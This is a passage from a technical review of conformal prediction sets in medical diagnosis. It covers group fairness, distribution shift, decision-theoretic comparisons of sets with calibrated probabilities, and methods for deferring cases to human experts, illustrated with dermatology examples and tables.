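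Liu and colleagues then compared five conformal methods on four tasks. On each task, fairness tended to be higher for methods with smaller gaps in set size and lower for methods with smaller gaps in coverage. They favour grouping the labels by difficulty and calibrating each cluster separately, with the same thresholds for everyone, which gave a good balance between fairness and accuracy. However, each trend rests on only five methods, and language models took the place of human participants, so a trial with people should come before any clinic relies on this method.

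There is still a good case for equal coverage. The participants in these trials had free choice, but under restricted choice, a group with 80% coverage can't have more than 80% of its cases diagnosed correctly. A specialist may also lose less from a long list than a member of the public who saw a photograph for one second. A clinic could equalise set sizes by shortening the lists of the patients who are hardest to diagnose, but this would hide the classifier's uncertainty and drop more true diagnoses. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses results from information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable. If photographs of one group contain less information about the diagnosis, no calibration method can make that group's lists both short and reliable, though better photographs or a better classifier might.

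A clinic could set a minimum coverage for each group without lowering any group's coverage by using the higher of the group's own threshold and the common one. It should then measure how accurate its dermatologists are for each group, because patients care about accurate diagnoses rather than coverage or set size.

### New patients, scanners and ways of working

Even well-chosen thresholds guarantee coverage only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A change in the mix of diagnoses is enough to break exchangeability. Suppose moles make up 80% of the calibration patients and have 95% coverage, while the other conditions have 70%, for an average of 90%. If family doctors start to treat the obvious moles themselves and moles fall to half of the clinic's patients, coverage drops to 82.5%, even though the classifier and camera haven't changed. Separate thresholds for each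 diagnosis would protect against this, as long as photographs of each condition still look the same.

New equipment changes the images. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain imaging research, lists differences in scanner strength, manufacturers' scanning sequences and patient populations as reasons exchangeability fails between hospitals. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a classifier to detect tumours in tissue slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others. Coverage met its target for the original clinics but fell short for the new ones. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

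*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for models of chronic kidney disease fell from 97% to 22% on another hospital's data, against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave a single answer for almost every patient there, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. A clinic that monitored only the size of the prediction sets would have thought the models were doing well.

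Longer lists are not a dependable warning sign of unfamiliar data either. In the cervical-cell study, adding noise to the images made the lists longer for only one of three networks. Images of bone marrow, which were new to all three networks, made the lists longer for only one, and not the same one.

Statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones can detect a change but may not show how much it will reduce coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight classification tasks in a supply chain at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a change in all eight, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the drop in coverage, which ranged from less than 1% on some tasks to more than 70% on others. On the worst-affected tasks, the models gave wrong answers with high confidence.

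The clinic can check coverage directly by comparing the lists with confirmed diagnoses. A fall to 22% would be obvious within a few dozen patients, but smaller changes take longer to detect. With 1,000 calibration cases and 400 confirmed diagnoses, observed coverage has a standard deviation of just under 2 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 85% would stand out. The clinic should also check coverage by group and by set size, which requires more cases.

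The confirmed diagnoses can be misleading. If the clinic biopsies only suspicious patches, it learns the coverage only for those patches. If the recorded diagnosis comes from a dermatologist who saw the list, she may have followed it when it was wrong, which would make coverage look higher than it is. Having a second expert diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing the list would avoid both problems.

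### What reweighting and online recalibration can repair

When the mix of patients has changed in a known way, the clinic can reweight its old calibration cases instead of collecting new ones. If patients over 65 made up 20% of the calibration set and now make up 40% of patients, each of their photographs should get a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2 when the clinic calculates the threshold, and each of the others a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The same approach works for a new mix of diagnoses, and Mehrtens and colleagues suggest taking that mix from recent patient records.

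Reweighting for age assumes that only the mix of ages has changed. It won't help if patients of the same age now have different conditions for reasons that the photographs don't show. It also won't help if images from a new scanner look unlike anything in the calibration set, because there are no similar images to give more weight to. The clinic then has to collect new ones.

Online recalibration doesn't require the clinic to know what has changed. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, the system adjusts its working error rate each time it learns a true diagnosis. It lowers the rate if the list missed the diagnosis, which makes later lists longer, and raises it slightly if the list included the diagnosis. This controls long-run coverage under almost any kind of change. The online method for editing a dermatologist's own lists adjusts its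 thresholds in much the same way.

However, it controls only average coverage, so high coverage on common conditions can still offset low coverage on rare ones. It also reacts slowly if biopsy results take weeks. And it restores coverage by lengthening the lists, without improving the classifier. If the classifier can't tell diagnoses apart in images from the new camera, the lists will return to 90% coverage by including almost every diagnosis. If the lists keep growing after recalibration, the clinic should treat that as a reason to retrain the classifier.

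### When experts disagree about the true answer

All these checks need a true diagnosis, and specialists don't always agree on one. The cervical-cell study used images of smears from women at a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts labelled each of 438 test images as normal, a low-grade change, a high-grade change or an artefact. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers treated the majority label as the truth when measuring coverage, then compared the conformal sets with all the experts' labels.

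With a 95% target, coverage ranged from 89% to 98%, depending on the network and the score. But across all the settings tested, the sets matched the experts' labels exactly for only about a third of the images. At the 95% target, no expert had chosen about a third of the labels in the average RAPS set. For 93% of the images, one combination of network and score produced a set with as many labels as the experts had used, but the labels were the same for only 29% of the images. The size of a set can therefore be a good sign that a case is ambiguous even when the set contains the wrong alternatives.

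The simplest score, LAC, also missed its 90% coverage target, reaching between 81% and 86%. One possible reason is that the test images were not exchangeable with the calibration images. High-grade changes made up 9% of the test images but less than 4% of the calibration images, and the test images came from only 25 slides. A different group of experts also labelled the test images than labelled the rest of the collection.

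A majority label also hides the minority's view, which may be the one that matters when one expert in four suspects cancer. If a clinic wants its lists to include every expert's diagnosis, it can record the highest nonconformity score among the experts' labels for each calibration image, instead of the score of the majority label. At least 90% of the lists would then contain every label that the panel would give, but the lists would be longer.

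## Deciding from a set or from probabilities

The classifier computes a probability for every diagnosis, but the list shows only which diagnoses passed the cut-off. A doctor choosing a treatment may need to know how likely each diagnosis is.

### The same list for two different risks

Suppose the dermatologist must decide whether to treat a patch now or wait. Treating carries a loss of 1 whatever the patch turns out to be. Waiting carries no loss if the patch is benign and a loss of 10 if it is malignant. One patient has a 5% chance of malignancy and another has a 45% chance, and we assume for now that these figures are correct. The expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the first patient and 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for the second, so she should let the first wait and treat the second. With these losses, treating is better whenever the chance of malignancy is above 10%.

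With a probability cut-off of 4%, both patients get the set {benign, malignant}. If she relies on the set alone, she must make the same decision for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. The sets would differ only if the cut-off lay between 5% and 45%, but the clinic chose its cut-off to reach a certain coverage, without considering the cost of treatment.

Calibrated probabilities avoid this problem. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 5 in 100 of the patches to which it gives a 5% chance of malignancy are malignant. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard result that people who want the best outcome on average can do no better than to treat calibrated probabilities as correct. This holds for any losses, so a colleague who assigns a loss of 30 to a missed malignancy can use the same 5% figure and decide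 to treat.

### What each display is worth to an ideal user

Hullman and colleagues measure the value of a display by how much it could reduce the losses of a perfectly rational user. This user knows how often each display occurs with each diagnosis. She works out the chance of each diagnosis given what she sees and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Without the display, she knows only the base rates and has to take the same action for every patient.

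Suppose that of every 100 patients, 80 have a 1% chance of malignancy, 10 have a 5% chance and 10 have a 45% chance. With the cut-off at 0.04, the 80 low-risk patients get the set {benign} and the other 20 get both labels, which gives 99.2% coverage.

| What she sees | Her best policy | Cost per 100 patients | Value of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wait for everyone | 58 | – |
| The set | Treat the 20 patients with both labels | 28 | 30 |
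| Calibrated probabilities | Treat the 10 patients at 45% | 23 | 35 |

The set provides most of the benefit here because it separates the 80 low-risk patients from the rest. It is less useful when patients with very different risks get the same set. A set computed from calibrated probabilities can never be more useful to an ideal user than the probabilities, since she could compute the set from them.

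Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by accuracy alone, which most of the experiments with people did. A doctor can judge the chances correctly and still be wrong about a particular patient, and accuracy counts all errors equally. In this example, diagnosing malignancy in the ten patients with a 45% chance of it would be wrong more often than right, but treating them reduces the total loss by 35.

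### How a person might use the set

Real users don't know how often each set occurs with each diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies they might follow instead, based partly on what participants in earlier studies reported. The table applies these strategies to the set {benign, malignant}. Its first row shows the ideal user who sees only the set.

| Use of the set | Rule | Assumed chance of malignancy | Decision for both patients |
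|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal use | Take the share of malignancies among all patients with this set | 25% | Treat |
| Check her own answer | Start from the base rates and rescale them to fit the set | 5.8% | Wait |
| Limit the options | Ignore unlisted answers and examine the rest | From her own examination | Depends on the examination |
| Spread belief evenly | Divide 100% equally among the listed answers | 50% | Treat |
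| Guard against the worst case | Choose the action with the smallest worst loss | Not needed | Treat |

The dermatologist checks her own answer by rescaling the base rates so that the probabilities of the listed answers add up to the coverage and those of the others add up to the error rate. Suppose moles make up 60% of patches, keratoses 25%, melanomas 10% and carcinomas 5%, and a system with 90% coverage gives the list "melanoma or mole". She would put the chance of a mole at 0.90 × 60/70, or 77%, and that of melanoma at 13%. She would divide the remaining 10% between keratosis (8%) and carcinoma (2%). In a variant, she also gives some weight to unlisted answers that resemble the listed ones, such as carcinoma when melanoma is on the list.

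She makes the mistake of using the set only to rule out diagnoses. A set that includes a dangerous diagnosis is also a warning, because suspicious patches get such sets more often. In the treat-or-wait example, a quarter of patients whose set contains both labels have a malignancy. But because that set excludes neither label, she still uses the base rate of 5.8% and waits. Without the sets, she would have waited with every patient, so they don't help her.

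A prediction set can save effort when it is much shorter than the full list of answers, but this one contains every possible answer. A user who gives each answer equal probability makes the same decisions here as an ideal user, but only by luck. If treating carried a loss of 4 instead of 1, the ideal user would let both patients wait because the average risk is 25%, while the user who assumed 50% would treat both.

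Guarding against the worst case makes decisions depend heavily on the chosen error rate. If the clinic asked for 99.5% coverage, every set would have to contain both labels. The dermatologist would then treat all 100 patients, for a total loss of 100. Without using any sets, she could have chosen to wait with every patient, for a total loss of 58.

Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is best for someone who has only a prediction set and wants to minimise average loss. They do not treat this as a decisive argument against sets, because people may not use probabilities ideally either.

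### Why a cautious decision-maker may want a set

Kiyani and colleagues defend sets for people who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average. For each patient, such a person wants an action and a guaranteed level of utility, which measures how good an outcome is. The outcome must reach the guaranteed level in at least 1 − α of cases:

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is the photograph, Y the true diagnosis, a(X) the chosen action, u the utility and ν(X) the guaranteed level. The aim is to make the average guaranteed level as high as possible. A similar measure in finance is called value at risk.

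The doctor uses the max–min decision rule. She finds each action's lowest utility among the listed diagnoses, then takes the action whose lowest utility is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this is the best rule in the worst case if she knows only the sets and their average coverage, and α is below 0.5. They also prove that even someone who knew the true probability of every diagnosis could achieve the best possible guarantee by applying max–min to suitable sets, so a well-designed set keeps all the information that this kind of decision-maker needs.

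These proofs assume that the utilities are known and that the action doesn't affect the diagnosis. The second proof also requires sets designed for the doctor's utilities. The optimal set contains every diagnosis for which the chosen action does well enough. If that action is a biopsy, the set can include both carcinoma and melanoma without lowering the guarantee, because a biopsy suits both. Designing such sets requires probabilities and utilities, so the theorem does not show that an ordinary conformal list is as good as the probabilities behind it. A set designed for one doctor may also be wrong for a colleague who weighs the risks differently.

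Their practical method, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates these sets from a classifier's probabilities and adjusts them on a calibration set to guarantee coverage. They tested it on chest X-rays showing normal lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. Maximising expected utility with recalibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but this policy did nothing for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With an error rate of 0.02, the set-based policy did nothing for less than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

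Part of this difference comes from the utilities the researchers chose. Doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient scored 10 points less than the best action, and ordering tests for a healthy person scored 6 points less. If those were the only two possible diagnoses, doing nothing would score best on average until the chance of COVID-19 reached 43%. A hospital that finds the 60% figure unacceptable presumably thinks missed cases are worse than these scores reflect. It could give missed cases a lower score and still use probabilities.

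### Losses outside the set

Max–min ignores every diagnosis that is not on the list, however serious it would be to miss. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, call the rule brittle for this reason and derive an alternative for people who want to minimise expected loss. If a set has coverage 1 − α for the patient in question, the highest possible expected loss from an action is

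worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The second term applies only when the loss is larger outside the set than inside it. Suppose a patient's set is {benign} and α is 0.05. Waiting has a worst expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the loss from treating. If the loss from a missed malignancy were 100, the worst expected loss from waiting would be 5, and treating would be better. Under max–min, waiting would be the choice in both cases because malignancy is not in the set.

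Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the loss for the most severe mistakes multiplied by ten. As the error rate rose, losses under Risk-Averse Calibration increased sharply, while losses under their own method stayed stable and close to those of the policy that used calibrated probabilities. If the goal is to minimize average loss, this result gives no reason to prefer sets to calibrated probabilities.

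An average guarantee can also hide one unsafe action. Suppose the guarantee holds for 97% of the patients who are told to wait but for only 77% of those sent for surgery. If one patient in ten has surgery, the overall figure is still 95%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for making the guarantee hold for each action separately. Unlike the original result, this one does not show that sets lose nothing, so a policy chosen without them may do better.

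### When the action changes the outcome

The dermatologist's decision can affect whether the patient is healthy a year later, although it does not affect whether a patch is melanoma. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the max–min approach to outcomes that depend on the action. Its method gives each treatment its own set of likely outcomes. The doctor compares the worst outcome in each set and chooses the treatment whose worst outcome is best.

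Even if each treatment's sets have 90% coverage, the sets for the chosen treatments may have less. The rule favours treatments whose sets look good, and a set may look good only because it wrongly omits a bad outcome. With two treatments, the chosen set could miss the actual outcome in up to 20% of cases. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage for the treatment that the rule selects, which they call policy-coupled coverage. They prove that, under this requirement, max–min is the best rule in the worst case and well-designed sets again lose nothing for a decision-maker who wants the highest guarantee.

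This requirement is circular because the sets determine the treatment, which in turn determines the outcome that they must cover. The method resolves this in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome of each treatment.
2. Use separate data to fix which treatment the rule will choose for each kind of patient.
3. Calibrate the sets on past patients who received the treatment the rule would have chosen, without changing that choice. Weight each patient by one divided by the probability of receiving the treatment.

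If a quarter of similar patients received a drug, each patient who received it gets a weight of 4. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a stronger drug to patients who looked ill in ways nobody recorded, the weights cannot correct for it.

Zheng and Jin tested the method on data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom were randomly chosen to receive an email. The outcome was whether the customer visited the company's website. The method kept coverage close to the target and gave a higher guaranteed utility than Risk-Averse Calibration, which used one set per customer. The test measured only the guaranteed utility, using utilities the researchers had chosen, so it does not show how much better the actual results would have been. Nobody has tested whether doctors can use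 a separate set for each treatment.

### What it takes to trust the probabilities

If patients with a stated risk of 5% actually have a 12% risk, the dermatologist should treat them, but the displayed risk would lead her to wait. Even with these wrong probabilities, conformal calibration would still give the sets their average coverage. The clinic can use the same past cases to correct the probabilities, but this becomes much harder as the number of diagnoses grows.

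Full calibration requires that, among all photographs with the same combination of probabilities, each diagnosis occurs as often as stated. If the clinic rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible combinations for two diagnoses, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Most of these combinations would have few or no past cases. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, note that under one natural definition, the number of samples needed to test for perfect calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

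Their own method needs far fewer samples because it multiplies the error for each combination by the share of cases that have it. The drawback is that errors on rare combinations get very little weight. In one version with a permitted error of 0.01, the probabilities could be completely wrong for a combination that occurs in fewer than 1% of cases.

Many decisions don't need full calibration, though. To decide between treating and waiting, the dermatologist needs only the combined probability of melanoma and carcinoma. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) presents a form of calibration for all decisions that depend on whether the answer belongs to a given group of classes. The data it needs grow polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of classes. A clinic with only one such decision can check that combined probability against past cases. If 400 past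 patients had a stated risk of about 5%, about 20 of them should have had a malignancy, with a standard deviation of about 4. If their true risk had been at the 10% treatment threshold, about 40 would have had one, a difference the clinic could easily detect.

As with coverage, probabilities that are right on average may be wrong for some groups of patients. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) studies how much data it takes to calibrate for many groups at once. Halving the error takes about four times as many cases if the probabilities only have to be calibrated on average, or for a small, fixed number of groups. It takes about eight times as many if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks.

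Calibrated probabilities are also not always useful. A system that gave every patient the base rate of 5.8% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the dermatologist decide whom to treat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder form of this problem on some datasets, where the model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Conformal sets built from such probabilities would be no more informative.

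Researchers also know little about how people react to a calibrated model compared with the original one, despite the many calibration methods (*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, 2025). Hullman and colleagues suggest that people who round a high probability up to certainty may consider more possibilities when they see a set.

### Information that only the doctor has

Suppose the 5% patient says that the patch has doubled in size since the spring, and such growth is six times as common in malignant patches as in benign ones. If the photograph gives no hint of the growth, the chance of malignancy rises to

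(0.05 × 6) / (0.05 × 6 + 0.95) = 24%

and the dermatologist should treat. She can do this calculation because the 5% figure gives her a starting point, which the set {benign, malignant} does not. However, if the classifier has already picked up signs of rapid growth in the photograph, she would count the same evidence twice.

Few doctors will do such calculations, and calibrated probabilities can mislead those who rely on intuition. People expect an outcome to be more likely when both they and the model are more confident of it. This expectation can fail even if the model is perfectly calibrated, because calibration does not depend on what the person knows. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) calls the largest such failure the alignment error.

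They studied this in a card game with 703 participants. In each round, people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw a model's probability and could change their guess. The model was perfectly calibrated for three groups of about 100 people, but the researchers varied the alignment error between the groups by biasing which cards people saw. When a person's first guess was not the best, people in the two groups with low alignment error were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess than people in the group with high error.

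The groups also saw different samples of cards, so alignment alone may not explain the better results. A fourth group allows a fairer comparison because it played under the same conditions as the group with high alignment error, except that the researchers had recalibrated the model's probabilities using the confidence other players had reported. Recalibration raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. A clinic could try the same kind of recalibration if it recorded the dermatologist's own estimate before showing her the model's output.

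Sets have the same weakness, since their coverage can also be much lower for patients with signs that the photograph does not show.

### Showing a set with probabilities attached

Zhang and colleagues, Cresswell and colleagues, and Babbar and colleagues all showed people sets without a probability for each answer, so the case for adding probabilities is mainly theoretical. That case is strongest when there are many possible answers, so that a list saves searching, and when the right action depends on how likely each listed answer is. Before using the probabilities, the clinic should check them against its own past cases, especially near the values at which a decision would change.

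If the probabilities fail this check and the clinic cannot correct them, it is better to show the set alone. A set may also be enough if the rule is to withhold a drug whenever a certain condition remains possible, but the clinic then needs high coverage for that condition in particular. Clinicians interviewed for an earlier study, which Hullman and colleagues cite, said they would use sets this way to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky.

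When the clinic shows probabilities, it should include the total for the unlisted diagnoses. For the dark patch, the display could show "melanoma 46%, mole 41%, all others 13%". It could also show the combined probability of the two cancers, 49%, if that determines the treatment. The listed diagnoses add up to 87%, which need not equal the system's average coverage of 90%. Showing both without an explanation would probably confuse people, so the screen should show the figure for the photograph, and the system's documentation should give the average coverage.

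## Choosing between one answer, a set and deferral

Once a clinic has decided how to build and display its lists, it still has to choose which photographs should get one. The classifier could classify the clear photographs by itself, and the dermatologist could read the doubtful ones with or without a list.

### One hundred patients under two policies

Suppose that 60 of every 100 photographs are easy and 40 are hard, and that the clinic can sort them in advance. The classifier's top answer is right for 98% of the easy ones, so both policies use it for those. Under deferral, the dermatologist reads the 40 hard photographs alone and gets 70% of them right. Under the prediction-set policy, she must choose from a list that contains the true diagnosis for 95% of the hard photographs. When the list contains the true diagnosis, she picks it 80% of the time.

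| | Deferral | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy photographs right | 60 × 0.98 = 58.8 | 60 × 0.98 = 58.8 |
| Hard photographs right | 40 × 0.70 = 28.0 | 40 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 30.4 |
| Total right | 86.8 | 89.2 |

The lists add 2.4 correct diagnoses per 100 patients, and she reads 40 photographs either way. The clinic would need about 850 hard photographs under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

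The easy photographs cancel out of the comparison. Under restricted choice, sets beat deferral on the hard ones when

coverage × pick rate > unaided accuracy

If prediction sets have 95% coverage and people are 70% accurate without them, the sets improve accuracy only if people pick the right answer more than 0.70/0.95, or about 74%, of the time when the set contains it. The table gives this break-even pick rate for other combinations of coverage and unaided accuracy.

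| Unaided accuracy on hard cases | 85% coverage | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 70% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 71% |
| 85% | 100% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 95% | Impossible | Impossible | 100% | 96% |

If she is allowed to give a diagnosis that isn't on the list, the left side of the rule gains a second term, which is the share of lists that lack the true diagnosis times her accuracy on those photographs. Her accuracy on photographs whose lists contain the true diagnosis then replaces the pick rate.

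This example assumes 95% coverage on the hard photographs alone, which ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose the clinic calibrates on all its photographs with an error rate of 0.05, and the lists for easy photographs never miss. All five misses per 100 patients then fall on the 40 hard photographs, where coverage is 35/40, or 87.5%. If the pick rate stays at 80%, she gets 0.875 × 0.80 = 70% of them right, the same as she achieves alone. The clinic should calibrate on hard photographs only, using a sorting rule it fixed beforehand. This raises the threshold, so the lists get longer and the pick rate may fall.

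The comparison also depends on how well the dermatologist does with the photographs she receives. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, objects to judging a system by its deferral rate, which leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. Its method counts the results and the cost of human review, then picks the cheapest policy that is reliable enough.

### Deferring some cases before calibrating on the rest

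In the example, the hard photographs get the lists. Babbar and colleagues divide the work differently in a method they call D-CP, which defers the cases that suit the expert and offers lists for the others. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier with one extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels. Training rewards a high score for "defer" on examples that the expert labels correctly, and the weight of that reward controls how often the system defers.
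2. Run the calibration cases through the classifier and remove every case for which "defer" scores highest.
3. For the remaining cases, drop the "defer" output and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the conformal threshold from these cases alone.
5. Defer a new case if "defer" scores highest. Otherwise, build a list with the new threshold.

The lists usually shrink because deferral tends to remove cases with high nonconformity scores. The clinic's 19 calibration photographs gave a threshold of 0.85, so a diagnosis needed a probability of at least 0.15 to be listed. If the rule defers four of the photographs, with scores of 0.10, 0.44, 0.85 and 0.93, 15 are left, and at an error rate of 0.1 the threshold becomes the highest remaining score, 0.76. A diagnosis now needs a probability of at least 0.24, which cuts the list for the faint patch from three diagnoses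 to two.

Babbar and colleagues offer a proof that the lists contain fewer wrong labels whenever the classifier's average loss is lower on the cases it keeps. The proof has a gap because they infer a higher cut-off from a higher average probability for the true label, but the cut-off depends on the worst tenth or so of the cases. Suppose the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.05 in 9 cases out of 100, 0.40 in 41 and 0.95 in 50. At an error rate of 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.40. If the system defers 40 of the middle group because the expert is good at them, the average rises, but the 9 worst cases now make up 15% of the remaining 60. The cut-off falls to 0.05 and the lists grow. A clinic should therefore check the list lengths on its own data, especially if its rule defers cases because the dermatologist is good at them rather than because the classifier is bad at them.

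When the system defers some cases, the coverage guarantee applies only to the rest. If it defers 20% of patients, the dermatologist diagnoses 70% of those correctly, and coverage is 90% for the others, then the true diagnosis is on the system's list or is the dermatologist's answer for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of all patients. The clinic also needs more labelled photographs, because calibration uses only those that the system wouldn't defer. At a 20% deferral rate, it needs 1,250 to have 1,000 left for calibration.

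Babbar and colleagues reject the simpler approach of calibrating on all cases and then deferring those with the largest prediction sets. Their reasons are that the coverage guarantee no longer holds for the remaining sets and that nothing ensures the expert is good at the deferred cases.

### How D-CP performed

The first tests simulated deferral on CIFAR-100, with a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time, and on CIFAR-10H, with answers sampled from labels people had given. The table shows the results for RAPS sets with an error rate of 0.1.

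| Share deferred | Average set, CIFAR-100 | System accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Average set, CIFAR-10H | System accuracy, CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.75 | 65.2% | 1.91 | 82.0% |
| 5% | 3.22 | 68.0% | 1.87 | 84.3% |
| 10% | 2.81 | 70.0% | 1.73 | 86.5% |
| 20% | 2.36 | 72.3% | 1.49 | 89.4% |

Some of the decrease in set size occurs because deferral removes many photographs that would have had large sets. If each deferred CIFAR-100 photograph counted as a set of all 100 labels, the average set size at 20% deferral would be about 22. The accuracy figures are also consistent with a system that uses the classifier's top label whenever it doesn't defer, so they measure deferral without anyone using a prediction set.

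People did use the prediction sets in a second experiment, where 60 participants named the subjects of 15 CIFAR-100 photographs. Half saw ordinary RAPS sets for every photograph. The other half saw the shorter D-CP sets for 12 photographs and, for the other three, a message that the classifier was unsure and was leaving the answer to them. Participants in both groups could give any answer, including one outside the set.

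| Measure | Ordinary sets | D-CP | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 15 photographs | 67% | 76% | 0.002 |
| Accuracy, 12 photographs with sets in both groups | 81% | 88% | 0.058 |
| Usefulness, out of 10 | 6.32 | 7.93 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the model, out of 10 | 6.87 | 8.00 | 0.006 |

Both kinds of set contained the right label for the 12 photographs, so any gain there came from having fewer wrong labels to choose from. Participants chose a wrong label from the set 19% of the time with ordinary sets and 6% with D-CP. Judging by the averages, people were right on the three deferred photographs about 28% of the time without a set and 11% with one. Those sets contained only wrong labels, and 93% of the answers came from them, although people were free to ignore them. This is a strong reason to withhold a set that is likely to omit the right label.

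But the researchers chose the photographs to bring out these effects. The ordinary sets left out the right label on three of the 15 photographs, twice the stated error rate, while the D-CP sets always included it. In real use, D-CP sets would leave it out about one time in ten. The experiment also had no group that worked without sets throughout, so it compares D-CP with giving everyone a set and doesn't show whether either is better than plain deferral.

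### Letting the list choose the expert

D-CP needs many cases labelled by the expert, and if she leaves, the clinic has to retrain the system. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the conformal sets to decide when to defer and to whom. Its method accepts the classifier's answer when the set holds a single label. When the set is longer, it sends the case to the expert who is best at telling the listed labels apart.

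They call this ability "segregativity". To measure it, the system takes the expert's past cases in which both her answer and the true label are on the current list, and calculates how often she was right. Suppose one dermatologist is right 85% of the time overall and another 75%. In past cases where both the answer and the truth were either melanoma or mole, the first was right 70% of the time and the second 90%. The system sends a photograph with the list "melanoma or mole" to the second dermatologist, and one listing all four diagnoses to the first.

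The system handles empty sets separately, using a rule that depends on the score. With LAC, the simplest score, it sends the case to the expert with the highest overall accuracy. With APS and RAPS, whose empty sets usually come from the clearest cases, it accepts the model's top label.

The researchers compared their method with learned deferral on skin images showing seven conditions. The nine experts were synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. The bracketed figures in the table are the shares of images that went to an expert.

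| Classifier | Classifier alone | Best expert alone | Best learned deferral | Deferral through sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 89.2% (15%) | 89.6% (39%) |
| VGG-11 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 90.2% (12%) | 90.0% (37%) |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 90.2% (7%) | 90.8% (32%) |

Accuracy was about the same, but each expert had labelled only 840 images for the set-based method, compared with 8,000 for learned deferral. The set-based method also sent experts two to five times as many images. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the learned method's extra classifier training, which left fewer doubtful cases. On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, the set-based method consulted an expert on 49% to 64% of photographs, while the learned methods consulted one on every photograph. The set-based method was right at least 99.2% of the time, and the learned methods were at most 0.4 percentage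 points more accurate. The leading learned method needed between 11,000 and 26,000 labelled photographs per expert to reliably overtake the set-based method.

The method assumes that an expert is equally good at recognizing every melanoma, so it can't account for, say, a dermatologist who struggles with melanomas on dark skin. It also doesn't limit how many cases one person receives. The experts in these tests never saw the lists, but a clinic could send the list with the photograph, since the system has already computed it.

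*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* selects experts and restricts their choice to a list of labels. Every expert first answers without help. The system ignores experts whose answer isn't on the list, finds the listed label that the remaining answers best support, and keeps the experts whose answer would be more likely than not if that label were true. Those experts choose again, this time from the list, and the majority decides. In simulations with five experts on CIFAR-10H, this gave 98.1% to 98.5% accuracy, depending on the classifier. One expert with a list reached 96.6% to 97.7%, and one expert alone reached 95.2%.

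To achieve this gain, five people have to read each photograph before the system selects whose second opinion to use. Bary and colleagues' method needs one person at most. For routine skin photographs, a second or third reader seems hard to justify for about one extra point of accuracy, although a clinic that already holds panels for difficult cases could use the method to weigh the votes.

### Why a single answer is no certificate

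Accepting every singleton, as Bary and colleagues do, is safe only if singletons are rarely wrong. The chosen error rate doesn't settle this. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the error rate among singletons for tasks with two labels. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so all other errors must be among the singletons:

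errors among singletons = (error rate − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

The table applies this to three systems that all have an error rate of 5%.

| Sets with both labels | Singletons | Empty sets | Singletons that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 87% | 3% | 2.3% |

In the second system, one accepted answer in eight is wrong, although the sets have 95% coverage. A weak classifier produces few singletons, and all the errors occur in them. With more than two labels, larger sets can also omit the correct label, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers.

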